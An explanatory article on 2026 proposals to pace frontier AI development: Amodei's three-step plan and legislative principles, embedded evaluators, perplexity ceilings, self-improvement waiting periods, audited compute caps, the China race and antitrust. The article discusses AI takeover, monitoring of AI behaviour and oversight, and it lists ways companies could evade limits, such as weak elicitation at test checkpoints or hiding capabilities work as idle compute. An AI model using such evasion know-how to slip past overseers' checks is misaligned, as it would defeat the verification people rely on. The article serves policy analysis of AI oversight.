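Slowing down can be useful even when only one company does it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay helped it move people into security and monitoring, and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Slowing down alone may also influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them. He says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had paused training and evaluation of their top models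 in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But each company chose how long to wait, and neither delay obliged other companies to slow down.

### What the July 2026 statement asks for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that the world currently lacks the tools to make more time for security and oversight. They wanted governments and companies to have that option, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

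The statement does not define how fast is too fast. Dean W. Ball, one of the signers, said that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A limit like that would have no effect until AI research had sped up further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race to survive, and that nobody was willing to stop alone. Ball and Gao want very different speeds of AI development, but both would need a way to set the speed.

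Some signers also commented on how to do this. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international and warned that a bad version could make things worse.

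### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. The steps don't have to happen in this order. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Amodei regards that step as the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development.

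Pacing, as he uses the term, would let training continue but give companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

The November sequel turns part of the plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles. Parekh summarizes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier. The last column lists Anthropic's closest existing practice.

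| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training | A pause in general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
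| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access at every frontier company | Access for METR |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match | A delay of at least six weeks for the next model |

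The second and fifth principles would change the most. Anthropic's current policy lets its own executives decide whether development can continue, whereas this law would let outsiders stop a training run. Amodei describes Anthropic's practices as experiments, so the company could drop them.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with both points but calls the safety standards Anthropic is encouraging others to match "woefully inadequate."

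### What evaluators inside the companies can see and publish

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. He compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

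Anthropic published its terms for outside evaluators in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

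Redactions would matter less for a pacing rule than they did for METR's assessment of Anthropic, because an evaluator could confirm that a company had stayed below a limit without revealing how it trains its models. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle give their models the same secret test, if the scope agreed with OpenAI allows it. Delays in publication could do more damage, because a company waiting to learn whether its competitor is still complying may stop complying before it finds out. Access is also voluntary, so a company that planned to break a limit could end the arrangement beforehand, although its competitors would probably notice.

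### Four quantities a rule could limit

| Limit on | How outsiders would verify it | How a company could get around it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at capability checkpoints | Evaluators test saved copies of the model during training, using questions the company hasn't seen | Keep the tested copy weak and add the missing ability later | Skills outside the test, and gains after the checkpoint |
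| Measured rate of progress | Evaluators score every internal model on a fixed index | Withhold strong models from testing, or argue for benchmarks that rise slowly | How dangerous the models already are |
| Computing power for capabilities research | Auditors compare records of every job with the company's stock of chips | Label capabilities work as safety work, or use chips the auditor doesn't know about | Better methods that need little computing power |
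| Automation of AI research | Evaluators check which models did which jobs | Use a model just below the cutoff, or call the work safety research | Progress from human ideas and larger training runs |

A limit on scores would give companies a reason to want low ones. Companies normally want their models to look capable, so evaluators watch for leaked answers and cheating. Under a limit, a company could put little effort into elicitation, or leave some of the training data out until after the test. Evaluators would have to do their own elicitation and keep testing until the company stopped changing the model.

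A limit on the rate of progress is hard to enforce quickly because evaluators need about five months to confirm that the pace has doubled. One solution is to set a maximum score for each date. Suppose the maximum is 100 on January 1 and rises by 14 points a year. A company whose model scores 107 in March would have to wait until July to use it. Evaluators wouldn't have to estimate a slope, and the limit would apply equally to a sudden jump and a lasting speedup. If the schedule had matched Anthropic's old trend line, the company would have had to wait about five months to use Mythos Preview. The uncertainty in a single score would still make the date when use is allowed uncertain by three or four months in either direction.

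The choice between a fixed ceiling and a rate limit also affects competition. Under a fixed ceiling, weaker companies can catch up with the leader. If a rate limit instead allows every company to improve only at the same rate from its current level, the leader keeps its lead. Companies will therefore disagree about the form of a rule even if they all want to slow down.

### Pretraining loss as a shared ceiling

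OpenAI has proposed a score for use in slowing AI development across companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Its logarithm is the training loss. Pachocki sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures even though they show competitors where it stands.

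Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37% to 47%. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a definite milestone.

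This has an advantage over a limit on training computation. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A company with better methods could stay within the limit and still build a much stronger model, but its loss would show the improvement.

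On December 4, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own loss curve and two objections. The first is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scales aren't comparable. An evaluator could test all the models on the same secret code, but would also have to adjust for how each model divides up text. In an invented example, one model has a loss of 0.76 per piece and averages four characters per piece, while another has a loss of 0.60 and averages three. The second looks better but is slightly worse per character, at 0.20 compared with 0.19.

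The other objection, that loss misses capability gained after pretraining, is harder to answer. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The 15.5-point difference equals almost 14 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, and all of it arose after pretraining. Kaplan warns that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path." Loss could still help decide when to start other tests, but a ceiling based on it would need a second limit on what companies do after pretraining.

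### How much time would a waiting period buy?

In his introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, the blogger Noah Smith writes that the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's speed limit would do this with a waiting period between training a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so its staff can use the new model for safety and security work immediately.

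*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

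Simple arithmetic shows the same effect. If a new model makes research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days sets the company back by w × (1 − 1/g) days:

| Wait | Setback if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |

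These setbacks are for each generation of models. Over six generations, with research 1.5 times as fast in each as in the one before, a 60-day wait per generation adds up to a setback of about four months, similar to Gould and Bostock's result. They conclude that Amodei's present proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

The waiting period matters more if the feedback loop becomes very fast. If a model could produce a better successor in a week, and each successor had to wait 60 days before starting on the next, each cycle would take 67 days instead of seven. That would allow about five cycles a year, compared with about 17 under a 14-day wait. Amodei calls the waiting period a control rod, after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It makes most sense as protection against a runaway feedback loop, and does much less to slow development at the pace of late 2026.

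To enforce the waiting period, evaluators would need records of which model did each piece of research. They would also need a definition of a new frontier model, because otherwise a company could make many small updates and argue that none was significantly more capable than the last. Comparing each update with the last model that completed the full wait would prevent this. Other measures could limit automation less directly. Under comprehension audits, for example, teams could automate only as much work as they could still explain.

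### Audited computing power and a 15% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would first disclose how they use their chips and have an independent auditor check the figures. They would then move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research.

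Each company would record the chip hours used by every job, along with details such as who ran it, which model it used and whether the results went into training. AI and human reviewers would classify the jobs. Because some chips are faster than others, the company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It would also estimate how much computing power sat idle, then publish the totals.

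The disclosures might look like this. The percentages are Larsen and Dean's illustration, not data from any company, and they don't add up to exactly 100.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

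The cap is adjustable, and the second column shows a setting slightly above the 15% that Larsen and Dean use for their estimate. Customers get far more of the chips in this version, so the company can earn money from computing power it is no longer allowed to use for capabilities research. That makes the cap easier to accept than switching the chips off. But the company could also use the extra income to buy more chips, and 15% of a larger total would give it more computing power for research.

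The audit depends on accounting for every chip-hour. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the hours it records as used or idle should add up to that total. An obvious way to hide work is to report it as idle time. If half of the 7% reported as idle were secretly capabilities research, a company at the 15% cap would exceed its allowance by almost a quarter. Chips the auditor doesn't know about are a bigger problem, and finding them would require purchase records or information from suppliers.

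Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This stops companies from relabeling capabilities research as safety work, but it also means some alignment training would count against the cap. A company might also train on customers' conversations, so the disclosures show separately how much serving customers contributes to training. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to define and that they aren't very confident in any of the details.

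They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by one year. They published this estimate on November 18, six weeks before the cap's assumed start. The estimate also depends on how much companies now spend on capabilities, how fast their computing power grows, and how well researchers can work with less computing power.

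A rough calculation shows how much the first two matter. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15% leaves it with a little under a quarter of its previous amount. If the company's total computing power triples every year, the research regains that amount after 16 months and stays 16 months behind where it would have been. If the true starting share is 40%, the lag is only 11 months. Progress might slip by less, because researchers would choose their experiments more carefully and keep finding better methods. A delay of about a year is plausible on these numbers, but nobody outside the companies knows the real starting share.

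Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their case for the disclosures doesn't depend on the cap, because any rule that slows AI has to restrict an input to development or make the use of that input less efficient, and a company could evade either kind of rule by using chips that nobody was checking.

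### China's place in the race

According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay while Chinese developers kept their pace, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Under the same conditions, a 60-day waiting period would use up four months, or a third to two thirds of the lead, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

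This is the strongest practical objection to a long slowdown in the United States alone. Amodei answers that the United States can also slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He supports three bills in Congress to tighten those restrictions. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat if they rely on copying American advances, though they would still be catching up while the Americans waited.

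An agreement with China would avoid the trade-off but would be harder to verify. American companies let embedded evaluators in, but each government would probably suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Audits of computing power might be easier to negotiate, since an inspector can count chips without seeing how a model works. So far, the two governments have agreed on much less. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

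### The antitrust dispute

Companies that agree to slow down together could violate US antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Safety is a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust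 experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A company can normally slow its own research without consulting others, and public support for the same idea from several executives doesn't by itself prove an agreement. The antitrust risk grows when companies make their plans depend on each other. If each company published audited figures and slowed only while the others did, the arrangement could resemble a cartel whose members monitor each other's output. The figures would help make the slowdown credible, but they could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

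A law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government instead of coordinating with its competitors. Safety standards that let companies compete freely once they comply are also easier to defend than a shared timetable for new models.

### Pause, pace or press on

Some critics consider pacing far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view the driver has to stop, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by at most 84 days, and only if research stopped completely during each one. Measurement uncertainty supports his position,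 since a company that can't tell how close it is to danger can't choose a safe speed. But a pause across companies needs the same verification as pacing, and someone would also have to decide when it could end.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose its benefits in the meantime. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists restraint, safety progress, and the ability to evaluate risk as the three factors in developing AI safely. Slowing down reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to make progress on safety. This favors pacing if researchers need to study frontier models, and a longer pause if the models are already too dangerous to build.

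The case against slowing down at all starts with AI's potential benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a one-year delay could lead to a great many preventable deaths. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the reduction in risk outweighs those deaths, which they can't estimate any better than the risk itself. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the September plan, although the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceX endorsed it within hours, according to Parekh.

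Others object to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change it. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. This is a good reason to be wary of a rule that limits every company to the same rate of improvement, but a weaker objection to Amodei's legislative principles, under which the government or licensed outsiders could block Anthropic's own models.

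The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

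Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" that same month. In early November, he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." His position could allow audits and agreements with companies, but probably not a law that lets an outside evaluator stop a training run. States could require some of the audits, but they can't negotiate a limit with China.
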